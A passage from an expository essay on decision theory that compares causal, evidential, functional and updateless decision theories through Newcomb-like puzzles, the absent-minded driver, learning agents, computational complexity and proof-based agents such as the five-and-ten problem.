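Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier stage that turns the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. A causal buyer knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose 25 cents on it, so he pays the 20 cents. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. An evidential agent who knew he would use CDT on Tuesday would also pay, so the fault seems to lie in the choice on Tuesday.

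The seller doesn't need to predict very accurately. If she were right only 51% of the time, she could put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. The causal buyer would still expect to gain at least a cent, while the seller would pay out about 99 cents for every dollar she took. People are often at least that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer were a computer program and the seller had read its source code, she could predict its choice perfectly, including how it breaks ties.

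An unpredictable coin would give the buyer an even chance of finding $3 in a $1 box, so he would profit on average. But a causal buyer never strictly prefers tossing a coin to taking the better box, so CDT doesn't require him to use one. The seller can also empty both boxes if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing it would then cause a loss, and the causal buyer would go back to choosing a box himself.

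Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, replies that this argument applies to a version of CDT that evaluates options by the beliefs the agent had before deliberating. On the version he prefers, a choice must maximise expected utility at the time the agent makes it. The buyer thinks a box is probably empty once he settles on buying it, and thinks both boxes are probably full once he settles on buying nothing, so he should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, the buyer profits on average and has no reason to pay the 20 cents on Monday. If she can foresee it, there is no equilibrium, and Schwarz sees no appeal in the idea that buying a box is right.

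This protects Schwarz's version of CDT, but not Joyce's. The proof that one box looks worth buying doesn't depend on when the buyer forms his beliefs. At the equilibrium between the two boxes, each looks worth 50 cents more than it costs, and Joyce lets the buyer pick either one. If the seller can predict which he picks, she still makes her profit.

Schwarz finds another example, from Gallow, more troubling. Three boxes, A, B and C, are arranged in a circle. You take one, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one round. A predictor has put $0 in the box she predicted you would end up with, $100 in the next one, and a debt of $100 in the one before. Suppose you take A. If she predicted you would keep it, box B holds $100, so swapping gains you $40. If she predicted you would swap, box A holds the debt, so paying $60 to swap saves you $100. CDT therefore recommends swapping either way.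 But if her prediction is correct, you pay $60 for an empty box, whereas someone who keeps the first box also gets $0 and doesn't pay the $60.

Schwarz compares this to Newcomb's problem, arguing that the set-up favours the evidential agent because only the causal agent's first box contains a debt. He is right about the contents of the boxes, but the predictor fills them according to which box each agent will end up with, not which theory it follows. A causal agent who kept the first box would have found no debt in it.

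### Death on Olympus

The coin and the boxes both leave a causal theorist room to argue about ties and whether anyone can predict how an agent breaks them. *Cheating Death in Damascus* offers a case meant to remove that room. The traveller can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Death has predicted where he will be. If they don't meet, the traveller lives forever, which he values at $1,000. If he dies on Olympus, he gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to him. Dying there is therefore worth $500 on balance, while surviving there is worth −$1:

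| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Each city has a higher payoff than Olympus wherever Death is, so both cities dominate Olympus. A causal agent therefore rejects the climb whatever he believes about Death's location. He goes to one of the cities and dies there, with a payoff of 0.

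Under FDT, setting the output to either city brings Death to that city, for a payoff of 0. Setting it to "climb" brings Death to Olympus, for a payoff of 500. The FDT and evidential agents both climb.

Death doesn't have to be perfect for this. Suppose he is right with probability *r* whichever place the traveller chooses, and divides his mistakes evenly between the other two places. Then

F(climb) = 500r − (1 − r) = 501r − 1

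F(stay) = F(flee) = 1,000(1 − r)

Climbing is better when *r* is above 1,001/1,501, or about two thirds. A causal agent refuses to climb at any level of accuracy.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* holds that every standard version of CDT has to reject the climb, however it treats instability. The only exception it names is Spohn's version, which also takes one box in Newcomb's problem. A causal theorist could recommend the climb by adopting Schwarz's backup rule. No option is stable, since someone on Olympus also thinks he would have been better off in a city, and deciding to climb is the unstable state worth the most to an agent in it. But the theorist would then be recommending an act that two others dominate, and preserving dominance is one of the main attractions of CDT.

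#### Whether the dominance argument begs the question

All sides agree that a dominance argument is sound only when the states don't depend on the act. The student who used one to justify not studying went wrong because her chance of passing depended on whether she studied. The sides disagree about what kind of dependence counts.

Joyce's statement of the dominance principle, which Lu quotes, requires the states to be causally independent of the act. Death's location satisfies that requirement, so the principle rules out climbing. Under FDT, the states must also be subjunctively independent of the act. Death's location is not subjunctively independent, so the table gives the traveller no more reason to avoid Olympus than the student had to avoid studying. Using dominance to refute the FDT traveller therefore begs the question by assuming that only causal dependence counts.

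It would also beg the question to reject CDT just because the climber gets $500 and the causal agent gets nothing. Causal theorists have heard this complaint about Newcomb's problem for decades, often as "If you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" Joyce's 1999 answer, as Lu summarises it, is that people who take both boxes usually find the opaque one empty, so they had worse options than people who take one, and they got the most they could from those options.

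Joyce also has an argument for holding Death's location fixed. An agent following EDT evaluates each act as if he were certain to perform it, so he judges staying and fleeing from standpoints that contradict each other. At least one of them also contradicts what he actually believes. An agent following CDT evaluates every act using the beliefs he actually has.

A functional decision theorist can accept that the acts need a common standpoint and deny that CDT has the right one. To compare acts, an agent must suppose things it doesn't believe, and a CDT agent supposes in turn that it is in Damascus, in Aleppo and on Olympus. The rule for working out what else would be different needs to stay the same across these suppositions. FDT applies one rule to all three options, holding Death's accuracy fixed instead of his location. So the dispute is about how to suppose an act, not about whether the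 agent is consistent, and this argument doesn't settle it either.

If a causal agent learned all this before Death made his prediction, he would pay up to $500 to have someone carry him to Olympus, because the arrangement would cause Death to predict Olympus. Once Death has made the prediction, he won't climb Olympus even if someone pays him a dollar to make up for the one he might lose there. He agrees with the FDT agent about which plan pays best, but denies that this gives him a reason to follow it after the prediction.

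Death on Olympus does add something to Newcomb's problem, however, because Joyce's answer about worse options doesn't carry over to it. If we assume perfect prediction in both problems, we can compare what each agent gets with the most that it could have got, holding the prediction fixed as CDT does:

| Choice | Payoff | Best payoff available, given the prediction | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, one box | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |
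| Newcomb, both boxes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Olympus case, either city | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Olympus case, climb | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |

In Newcomb's problem, the agent who takes both boxes does get the most he could have, given what was already in them. By his own theory, the causal agent who dies in Damascus could have done better, because going to Aleppo would have got him $1,000. That was also the most the climber could have got, and the causal agent fell further short of it. He can say that he couldn't know which city was safe and that each looked worth $500 while he was undecided, but he did know that he would choose the wrong one.

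## When the best policy is also self-ratifying

In Death on Olympus, the best policy is to climb, but a causal agent that had chosen to climb would wish it hadn't. The two ways of choosing don't always conflict. In the absent-minded driver problem, a causal agent that checks its plan one act at a time would not change the plan that an updateless agent computes at the start. That problem has no predictor, but similar calculations apply in Death in Damascus if Death is a little less powerful.

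### The absent-minded driver

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) imagine a man in a bar planning his drive home. Getting home is worth 4 to him, and he has to leave the highway at the second exit to do it. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

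He therefore needs one rule for both intersections. Always exiting gets him 0 and always continuing gets him 1. He can do better by randomising afresh at each intersection. If he continues with probability *p*, the trip is worth

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

Deciding by a fair coin gives him an expected payoff of 1.25. The slope of V is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3, so the best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, for an expected payoff of 4/3.

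The puzzle is what the driver should think once he reaches an intersection. Suppose first that he has no coin and has planned to continue. He will pass both intersections, so he thinks he is equally likely to be at either. Exiting now seems worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, which is better than the 1 he planned for, even though he knew in the bar that he would reach an intersection. But if he is the kind of driver who exits, he must be at the first intersection, where he should continue, so he is in the same loop as the traveller in Damascus.

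The coin gets him out of it. A driver who continues with probability *p* reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on a fraction *p* of trips, so his credence that he is at the first is 1/(1 + p). With p = 2/3, this is 3/5. Suppose he now considers changing what he does at this intersection only, and takes it as given that he follows the plan at the other. Then

Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

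Continue: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

The two acts tie, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) defend this way of reasoning and conclude that the puzzle contains no paradox or inconsistency.

For any *p*, continuing beats exiting by (4 − 6p)/(1 + p), which is the slope of V divided by the average number of intersections he reaches per trip. If he raises *p* very slightly, he raises it at every intersection he reaches, so the effect on the whole trip is the sum of the effects of changing one act at a time. At the best *p* that sum is zero, so the two acts must tie at an intersection.

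The calculation goes wrong if the driver keeps the same credences but supposes he is changing more than one act. Piccione and Rubinstein consider a driver who chooses a new probability for this intersection and any later one, while holding fixed his credence about where he is. The only plan he would not revise is to exit with probability 5/9. A commenter on *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a post by Wei Dai about the paper of the same name, tried letting the credence change with *p* and maximising the average value across intersections.

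| What the driver varies at an intersection | Probability of continuing | Value of the trip |
|---|---|---|
| This act only | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| This act and later ones, with his credence fixed | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| His whole policy, with his credence changing to match | 0.53 | 1.28 |

The commenter explained that the last method is wrong because it averages over intersections, which counts a trip through both of them twice. Such a trip includes two decisions but yields only one payoff. This double counting is also why, under the best plan, each act looks worth 8/5 even though the trip is worth only 4/3.

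Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best plan always passes the test of changing one act at a time, but they don't commit to that test. They find some appeal both in treating one's other acts as fixed and in expecting to repeat whatever one does now. They also suggest that standard expected utility theory may not apply here, because it requires states of the world that don't depend on the agent's acts, and "being at the second intersection" depends on what the driver did at the first.

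As at the equilibrium in Damascus, the tie means that a causal theory needs an extra rule telling the driver to carry out his plan. According to the wiki page *absent minded driver dilemma*, a logical decision theorist instead repeats the calculation he made at the bar and gets 2/3 directly. Dai asks why Aumann, Hart and Perry didn't recommend this, since their method is more complicated and plans that aren't the best can also satisfy it.

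### A stable policy can be the worst one

Suppose an agent has to choose A or B twice and won't remember the first choice when it makes the second. Choosing A both times pays 2, choosing B both times pays 1, and a mismatch pays nothing. If it chooses A with probability *a* each time, its policy is worth

V(a) = 2a² + (1 − a)²

Always choosing A is the best policy. But if the agent expects to choose B both times, switching to A once would cause a mismatch and reduce its payoff from 1 to 0. Always choosing B is therefore also self-ratifying, although it yields half the payoff of always choosing A.

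In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) use the same payoffs for a game against an opponent who draws its act from the agent's own policy. They point out a third self-ratifying policy: choosing A with probability 1/3. Both acts then have an expected payoff of 2/3. The policy's expected payoff is also 2/3, the lowest of any available policy.

An agent that watches its own inclination could settle on either pure policy. If it starts less than one-third likely to choose A, B looks better, and deliberation makes it more and more confident that it will choose B. If it starts above one third, it moves towards A. An agent that compares policies directly chooses A wherever it starts.

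The driver's puzzle and this one are instances of a general result that Jessica Taylor proved in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016). Her agents respond only to what they currently observe and remember nothing earlier. "SIA" is the self-indication assumption, here meaning that the agent's credence in being in a situation is proportional to how often its policy would put it there. She shows that every policy that is best when judged from the start is also stable for a causal agent with these credences. Her argument generalises the one about the driver's slope. If the agent sometimes took an act that looked worse than another, shifting a little probability to the better act would raise the value of the whole policy, so the policy couldn't have been the best.

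Newcomb's problem fits this framework if the predictor predicts by running a copy of the agent. Taylor doesn't see how to extend the result to cases where no such copy exists, such as when the agent simulates the predictor. She also stresses that stability is necessary but not sufficient for a policy to be best.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer added an intermediate kind of stability in 2022, as Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) report in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. When an evidential agent considers a new response to an observation, it supposes that it responds that way every time it makes the observation. It weighs whole histories by their probability and doesn't count one twice for containing two decisions, so its credences differ from Taylor's. Every best policy is stable for this evidential agent, and every policy stable for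 this agent is stable for the causal one, but neither converse is true.

The evidential test rules out always choosing B, because an agent considering a switch to A supposes that it would switch on both occasions. The test can still fail when the agent has two different observations to respond to. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, an agent chooses among L, C and R once or twice, without being able to tell the occasions apart, and then chooses between X and Y. It gets 5 for the sequence L, R, X, 1 for R followed by Y, and 0 for every other sequence.

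| Policy | Value | Stable for |
|---|---|---|
| Always C, then X | 0 | The causal agent |
| Always R, then Y | 1 | Both agents |
| L or R with equal probability, then X | 5/4 | Both agents |

An agent following the second policy gains nothing by changing its first response alone, and it loses by switching from Y to X alone. It gains only by making both changes together. UDT considers the combined change because it ranks complete maps from observations to acts.

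### A Death who tosses his own coin

These results apply to Death in Damascus if Death can't foresee how a coin will fall. Suppose Death predicts the traveller's choice by running a model of him, with a separate coin toss whenever the traveller would toss a coin. Death then goes to the city that the model outputs. He knows exactly how likely the traveller is to stay in Damascus, but not whether the traveller will stay.

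If the traveller stays with probability *s*, Death is in Damascus with probability *s* too, independently. The two miss each other with probability 2s(1 − s), and the traveller pays the fare with probability 1 − s. His policy is worth

V(s) = 2,000s(1 − s) − (1 − s)

The slope, 2,001 − 4,000s, is zero at s = 2,001/4,000, so the best policy is to stay with probability 0.50025. In the standard case, where Death also foresees how the coin lands, the same policy is worth only −(1 − s).

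| Probability of staying | Value if Death's model tosses its own coin | Value in the standard case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.50025 | 499.500125 | −0.49975 |
| 0.5005 | 499.50 | −0.4995 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The third row is the equilibrium that Joyce's procedure reaches. Against this weaker Death, its estimated value of $499.50 is accurate, and only about an eightieth of a cent below the value of the best policy. The gap grows with the fare. With a $200 fare, the equilibrium policy of staying with probability 0.6 is worth $400 on average, while the best policy, staying with probability 0.55, is worth $405.

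Joyce's traveller misses the best policy because he ignores his policy's effect on the model. He can correct this while remaining a causal agent if he is unsure whether he is the traveller or the model. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies this approach, which several earlier writers had suggested for Newcomb's problem. An agent might think it has an even chance of being the predictor's simulation. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If it isn't, taking one box costs $1,000. The expected gain from one-boxing is therefore ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

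In Damascus, suppose the agent gives each possibility a probability of one half and, even if it is the model, cares about what happens to the traveller. It takes the other one's probability of staying to be *s*. The acts are then worth:

| | If it is the traveller | If it is the model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1,000(1 − s) | 999(1 − s) | 999.5(1 − s) |
| Flee | 1,000s − 1 | 1,001s − 1 | 1,000.5s − 1 |

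The averages are equal when 2,000s = 1,000.5, which gives s = 0.50025 again. The equilibrium moves halfway back towards one half because in both roles a choice to flee affects whether Death and the traveller meet, but the agent pays the fare in only one of them.

Cooper and colleagues ask how far this approach can go when a predictor depends on the agent in a more complicated way. In one of their examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Dorothea can get exactly this relation by imagining that Theodora runs three simulations of her, copies the majority's choice with probability 5/6, and otherwise does the opposite. In the story, Theodora takes a sleeping drug that makes her forget and has to choose twice, so there would be six simulations and one real Dorothea.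 Dorothea therefore gives herself a one-in-seven chance of being real, and with that credence the best policy is stable for her as a causal agent.

They extend the method to any relation that is smooth enough, even when no finite number of simulations reproduces it exactly. They require that the predictor's probabilities not jump when the agent's policy changes slightly, and that the agent's act and the predictor's come from separate random draws once the policies are set.

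### Why the standard case is different

In the standard case, Death breaks the second condition because his location matches the result of the traveller's own coin. If a traveller facing this Death reasoned that he himself might be the model, he would still arrive at 0.50025, but he would lose about 50 cents on average instead of nothing. To work out the balance, he considers the case where he stays and his counterpart flees, which never happens with this Death.

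The driver would be in the same position if he had to toss his coin in the bar and obey the result at both intersections. Continuing with probability *p* would then be worth *p*, so he should always continue. But once he was sure of continuing, a single exit would look worth 2 to him, compared with 1 for continuing. Dai's post makes the same point about a driver with no coin, who has a best plan but no stable one. Randomising gives the driver a stable plan only because the coin can land differently at each intersection.

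According to Cooper and colleagues, the simulation approach differs from theories such as FDT in what the agent can influence. An agent that wonders whether it is a simulation can influence its physical act or the prediction, but not both. An FDT agent sets both at once, so it doesn't consider the possibility that they differ.

Stuart Armstrong argued in 2017 that a causal agent in equilibrium should end up at FDT's answer. In *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step*, he adds a step to the standard case that shouldn't matter causally. The traveller outputs a number X between 0 and 1 instead of picking a city. A random process then produces another number, Z, in the same range, and he flees if Z is less than X and stays otherwise. Choosing X therefore amounts to choosing a probability of fleeing. Death foresees both numbers.

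Armstrong then has the traveller consider each possible value of X. If he sets X to *x*, Death will be in Aleppo exactly when Z is less than *x*, so the two always meet and the traveller pays the fare with probability *x*. The value of this choice is −*x*, which is highest at X = 0, so the traveller stays in Damascus.

The traveller could also randomise over X itself, and treat Death as drawing his own X separately. This returns him to the old equilibrium, with X = 0 about half the time and X = 1 otherwise. Armstrong replies that this describes a different being, "Average Death", who knows only how likely each X is. By Joyce's own standard, the traveller should use his knowledge of which Death he is facing. Armstrong concludes that equilibrium CDT is an incomplete version of FDT and gives different answers when someone adds a step that has no causal effect.

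A defender of Joyce can object to the step where the traveller revises his opinion about Death separately for each value of X. Joyce would have him compare all values of X using the beliefs he has at the time. If he expects to set X to 0, he thinks Death is in Damascus, and setting X to 1 looks worth $999. The extra step doesn't change this comparison. Armstrong anticipates the complaint that his method is no longer causal, and answers that looking for an equilibrium has already undermined the causal approach. A causal theorist needn't accept that answer.

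His comparison of the two Deaths is harder to answer. Joyce's procedure settles on 0.5005 against both, even though staying for certain is the best policy against one and forfeits about $499.50 against the other.

Armstrong had first argued, in *[Error]: Statistical Death in Damascus*, that Joyce's equilibrium and FDT agree when Death knows only the traveller's probabilities. He soon marked the argument as wrong but left it online. He had set Death's probability equal to the traveller's and then maximized expected utility, which gives the best policy, a 1,999/4,000 chance of fleeing. To find a causal agent's equilibrium, he should have held Death's probability fixed, found the value at which fleeing and staying are equally good, and only then set the two probabilities equal, which gives 999/2,000.

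### Agents that learn from experience

An agent can also arrive at a policy by trial and error, without any theory of choice. Bell and colleagues study a common kind of learning program that estimates the reward from each act, usually takes the act with the highest estimate, and updates its estimates as rewards come in. In their problems, the reward can depend on how likely the program was to take each act, as well as on the act it takes. They give the example of self-driving cars, which other drivers may cut off more often once they know the cars are cautious.

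They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, with accurate estimates and vanishing random exploration, the policy must be self-ratifying. If some act were better, given its policy, than the ones it was taking, its estimates would eventually reflect this and it would change its behaviour.

In this version of Newcomb's problem, a learner that always takes one box gets 10, and one that always takes both gets 5. But whatever the learner's current policy is, taking both boxes yields 5 more on average than taking one. Taking both is therefore the only self-ratifying policy, and the learner can't settle on one-boxing, even though it's the best policy. The learner credits each act only with the reward that follows it, so it doesn't account for how a policy of one-boxing increases what the predictor puts in the boxes.

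Learners can do better in Death in Damascus. In the version Bell and colleagues use, there is no fare, and Death picks his city with the same probabilities as the agent but in a separate draw. Choosing each city half the time is then both the best policy and the only self-ratifying one. In their uneven version, surviving pays 10, dying in Damascus pays 0, and dying in Aleppo pays 5. Going to Aleppo with probability *a* has an expected payoff of 20a − 15a², which is five times the absent-minded driver's formula. The best policy is therefore a = 2/3, which is again the only self-ratifying one.

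The learner can ignore its effect on Death here because the payoffs are symmetrical. It gets 10 whether it is in Damascus and Death is in Aleppo or the other way round. A change in its act therefore does as much good or harm as the same change in Death's prediction, and leaving out one of the two effects doesn't change the point at which they balance. The payoffs are slightly asymmetrical when there is a fare, as in the standard version, and much more so in Newcomb's problem.

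Even when a suitable policy exists, the learner may not settle on it. One standard design takes the act with the highest estimate except when it occasionally explores, so it can never choose each city half the time. A second design favours acts with higher estimates by a margin that grows over time. In experiments on the uneven version, it reliably reached the 2/3 policy as long as the margin grew slowly enough. Bell and colleagues then constructed a problem with three acts, the "Repellor Problem", in which the only self-ratifying policy is to choose all three equally often. When the second design gets close to that policy, what it learns tends to move it away, and they prove that it almost certainly never settles.

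A learner can instead estimate the value of whole policies. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners converge on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes Bell and colleagues' negative results as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. It implements an agent for one-step and Newcomb-like problems. The agent allows for uncertainty about how the environment responds to its policy, and judges each policy by the lowest expected reward consistent with that uncertainty.

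### What one pass costs

In Damascus, finding the best policy takes a line of algebra. For an agent with many observations and an imperfect memory, finding the best policy can be much harder than finding a stable one. To measure the difference, Tewolde and colleagues write the value of a policy as a polynomial in the agent's action probabilities, such as 4p − 3p² for the driver, and ask how hard it is to find the maximum.

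If the agent remembers everything, a method from 1992 finds the best policy in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If it forgets, finding the best policy is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in the class NP, which includes many scheduling and routing problems. This is true even when the agent makes only one kind of observation and the problem ends after three steps. Finding a policy close to the best is also hard in general, unless NP problems have fast randomised solutions.

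A causal agent's stable policies are easier to characterise. Tewolde and colleagues prove that they are exactly the policies that no small change improves in proportion to its size. The agent can therefore look for one by starting with any policy and repeatedly making small improvements. For many problems, including the absent-minded driver's, finding an approximately stable policy is in the complexity class CLS. Computer scientists expect the hardest problems in CLS to have no polynomial-time method either, but those problems can't be NP-hard unless a widely held conjecture about NP is false.

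The drawback is that the policy the agent finds may be a poor one. In the example with L, C and R, an agent that always chooses C gets nothing. If it moves a small probability *e* from C and divides it between L and R, it gains only (5/4)e², because it has to depart from C twice in a row to get anything. For a 1% change, that is 0.000125. The slope at the starting point is zero, so an agent that follows the slope keeps choosing C, although a policy worth 5/4 is available. Checking whether any stable policy is worth at least a given amount is again NP-hard. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers related problems for teams whose members have to act separately.

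Taylor hoped that the link between best and stable policies would give an updateless agent a faster method in some cases. The agent could climb to a stable policy from each of many starting points and keep the one with the highest value. With independent coins, this method could find the best policy. If Death foresees the coin, however, it would never find the policy of staying with certainty, because that policy isn't stable.

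## What would be true if the algorithm gave a different output

To value fleeing at −$1, the traveller works out what would happen if his decision algorithm returned "flee". If the algorithm in fact returns "stay", this supposition is mathematically impossible. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible premise a *counterpossible*. FDT needs one for every option the agent doesn't take. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of them FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

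To work out what would be true if its algorithm gave a different output, an agent could use a graph that already contains the answers, or try to prove them from a description of the world. It could also derive them from a general theory of impossible suppositions, but *Cheating Death in Damascus* says no full theory of that kind exists yet.

### A graph supplied in advance

Yudkowsky and Soares first define FDT with an operator called "true", which would take any logical sentence and return the agent's probabilities for a scenario in which that sentence holds. The traveller would apply it to "my algorithm returns 'flee'" and read off where Death is. Since Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to define this operator, they make the graph an input to the theory instead. The traveller can then follow the arrow from the output to Death's location without reasoning about arithmetic.

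CDT also takes its graph as an input, but Pearl has explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment. Nobody has done the same for arrows that start from a calculation, and no experiment can change what 6288 + 1048 equals.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard this difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory, and people often notice that someone is predicting them and take it into account. An FDT agent also needs only a narrow class of counterpossibles, those about how predictions of its act would change if its output were different. This is reassuring in Death in Damascus, where the story specifies how the prediction would change, but less so when the facts fit more than one graph.

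Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the traveller can't avoid the impossibility by imagining that he has a different algorithm. He could go through a list of other functions, such as one that always returns "flee", and ask how he would do with each, but Death examined the function the traveller actually has. If the traveller imagines replacing only the function in his own head, Death is still in Damascus, and fleeing looks worth $999. To get the answer −$1, he has to imagine Death predicting as if the original function had returned "flee", which is the same impossible supposition.

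### Deriving the answer by proof

Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that replaces the graph with a search for proofs. It represents the world as a program E() that computes an outcome, and the agent as a program A(). Every copy or prediction of the agent is inside E(), so nobody has to find them by hand. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, and for each policy it looks for a proof of "if A() returns this policy, then E() returns this outcome" in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It adopts the first policy for which it finds a proof.

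For the traveller, E() uses the result of A() twice, once to place him and once to place Death. The search goes as follows:

1. It looks for a proof that staying or fleeing leads to 1,000. It finds none, because the traveller and Death always end up in the same city.
2. It looks for a proof that either leads to 999, and again finds none.
3. It looks for a proof that staying leads to 0. If A() returns "stay", both are in Damascus and the payoff is 0, so the proof exists and the procedure returns "stay".

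No computer could carry out this procedure in general, because it requires knowing whether a proof of any length exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice, not write a practical program. They are more concerned that the definition sometimes picks the wrong policy.

In an example from Slepnev, a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human reasons that the agent will foresee whatever he writes, so he writes 9. The agent does foresee it and writes 1, so it gets $1 and the human gets $9, even though the agent is the better predictor.

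A more basic problem is the meaning of "if" in formal logic, where a conditional with a false first half is true regardless of its second half. So once a theory proves that an agent won't do something, it can also prove that doing it would lead to any outcome. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a program that always returns "Low", in a world where High is worth 3, Med is worth 2 and Low is worth 1. Arithmetic proves that the program doesn't return "Med", and therefore that if it did, the outcome would be worth 3. The search may then report Med as the program's best policy. Similarly, if a man rides to Aleppo by reflex whenever Death speaks to him, the theory can prove that he would live if he stayed.

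### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show how the same feature of logic can make an agent choose badly for itself. The agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. The world program U() returns the value of the bill it takes. The agent's own program, A(), works like this:

- Spend some time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10.
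- If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, take the $5.
- Otherwise, take the $10.

You might expect this agent to take the $10. If it searches for long enough, however, it always takes the $5. The reason is Löb's theorem, published in 1955. The theorem states that if a theory can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". The argument then has six steps:

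1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The agent's search then finds a proof of P. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well, because a conditional with a false first half is true.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's theory can follow steps 1 to 4, so it can prove this.
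6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although it contains no logical error. The agent rejects the $10 because of a conditional that is true only because the agent rejects the $10. Searching longer doesn't help, because it makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

The traveller could lose his dollar in the same way. Suppose his program stays unless it finds a proof that fleeing pays more, and −2 is among the payoffs it considers. Let P now be "if he flees he gets −1, and if he stays he gets −2". If P is provable, he flees and gets −1, which makes both halves of P true. So P is provable, and he pays to go to Aleppo because he has proved that staying would cost him $2, although it would in fact have cost him nothing.

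Agents that don't use proofs can have similar trouble. An EDT agent, for example, can't assign a value to an act it is certain it won't perform. More generally, Demski and Garrabrant warn that if a method wrongly rates an act as bad, the agent won't perform it and may never get the feedback that would correct the mistake.

### The chicken rule

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) considers an agent that goes along with any proof about what it will do. An adversary could get this agent to do anything. A proof that the agent will perform an act would make the agent perform it, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. To avoid this, the agent must be willing to defy the proof.

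Before its ordinary search, an agent that follows the "chicken rule" looks for a proof that it will not perform a particular available act. If it finds such a proof, it performs that act immediately.

If the agent's theory is consistent, this rule never takes effect, so it can't cause reckless behaviour. Suppose the theory proved that the agent won't take the $10. The agent would find the proof and take the $10. The theory could then also prove, from the agent's program, that the agent does take the $10, which contradicts the first proof.

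The rule also removes the spurious proof. P implies that taking the $10 leads to $0, while the code of U() shows that it leads to $10, so together they imply that the agent doesn't take the $10. A few more steps would therefore turn a proof of P into a proof that the agent won't take the $10, and the agent would respond by taking the $10. So as long as the chicken rule's search goes slightly further than the ordinary one, the ordinary search can't find a proof of P. In the traveller's case, a proof that staying costs $2 would lead to a proof that he won't stay, and he would respond by staying.

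Soares and Fallenstein's procedure doesn't need a separate rule to evaluate itself. If the procedure could prove that it won't choose some policy, it could also prove that the policy leads to the best outcome on its list, which would give it a reason to choose that policy. They credit Tsvi Benson-Tilsen with showing that, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the procedure picks the best policy for which it can prove an outcome.

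Under the graph version of FDT, the traveller's ignorance of his own output is convenient but not necessary, since predicting himself wouldn't change his answer. A proof-based agent has to be ignorant of its output, because if it could prove what it was going to do, it could prove anything about the alternatives, and comparing them would be pointless. The chicken rule prevents it from proving what it will do, even if it has a complete copy of its own program and never makes a mistake. Death can still predict it by running the program to the end or reasoning from stronger axioms.

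The rule protects the agent only until it makes its choice. Once the traveller has proved that he stays, he can again prove anything about what would have happened if he had fled, so he can't use this method to explain afterwards why staying was better. The rule also requires the agent to check proofs correctly, because an agent tricked into accepting a faulty proof that it wouldn't jump off a cliff would jump.

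### What follows from a mathematical falsehood

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz reproduces objections he made when refereeing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. Three of them concern the impossible supposition.

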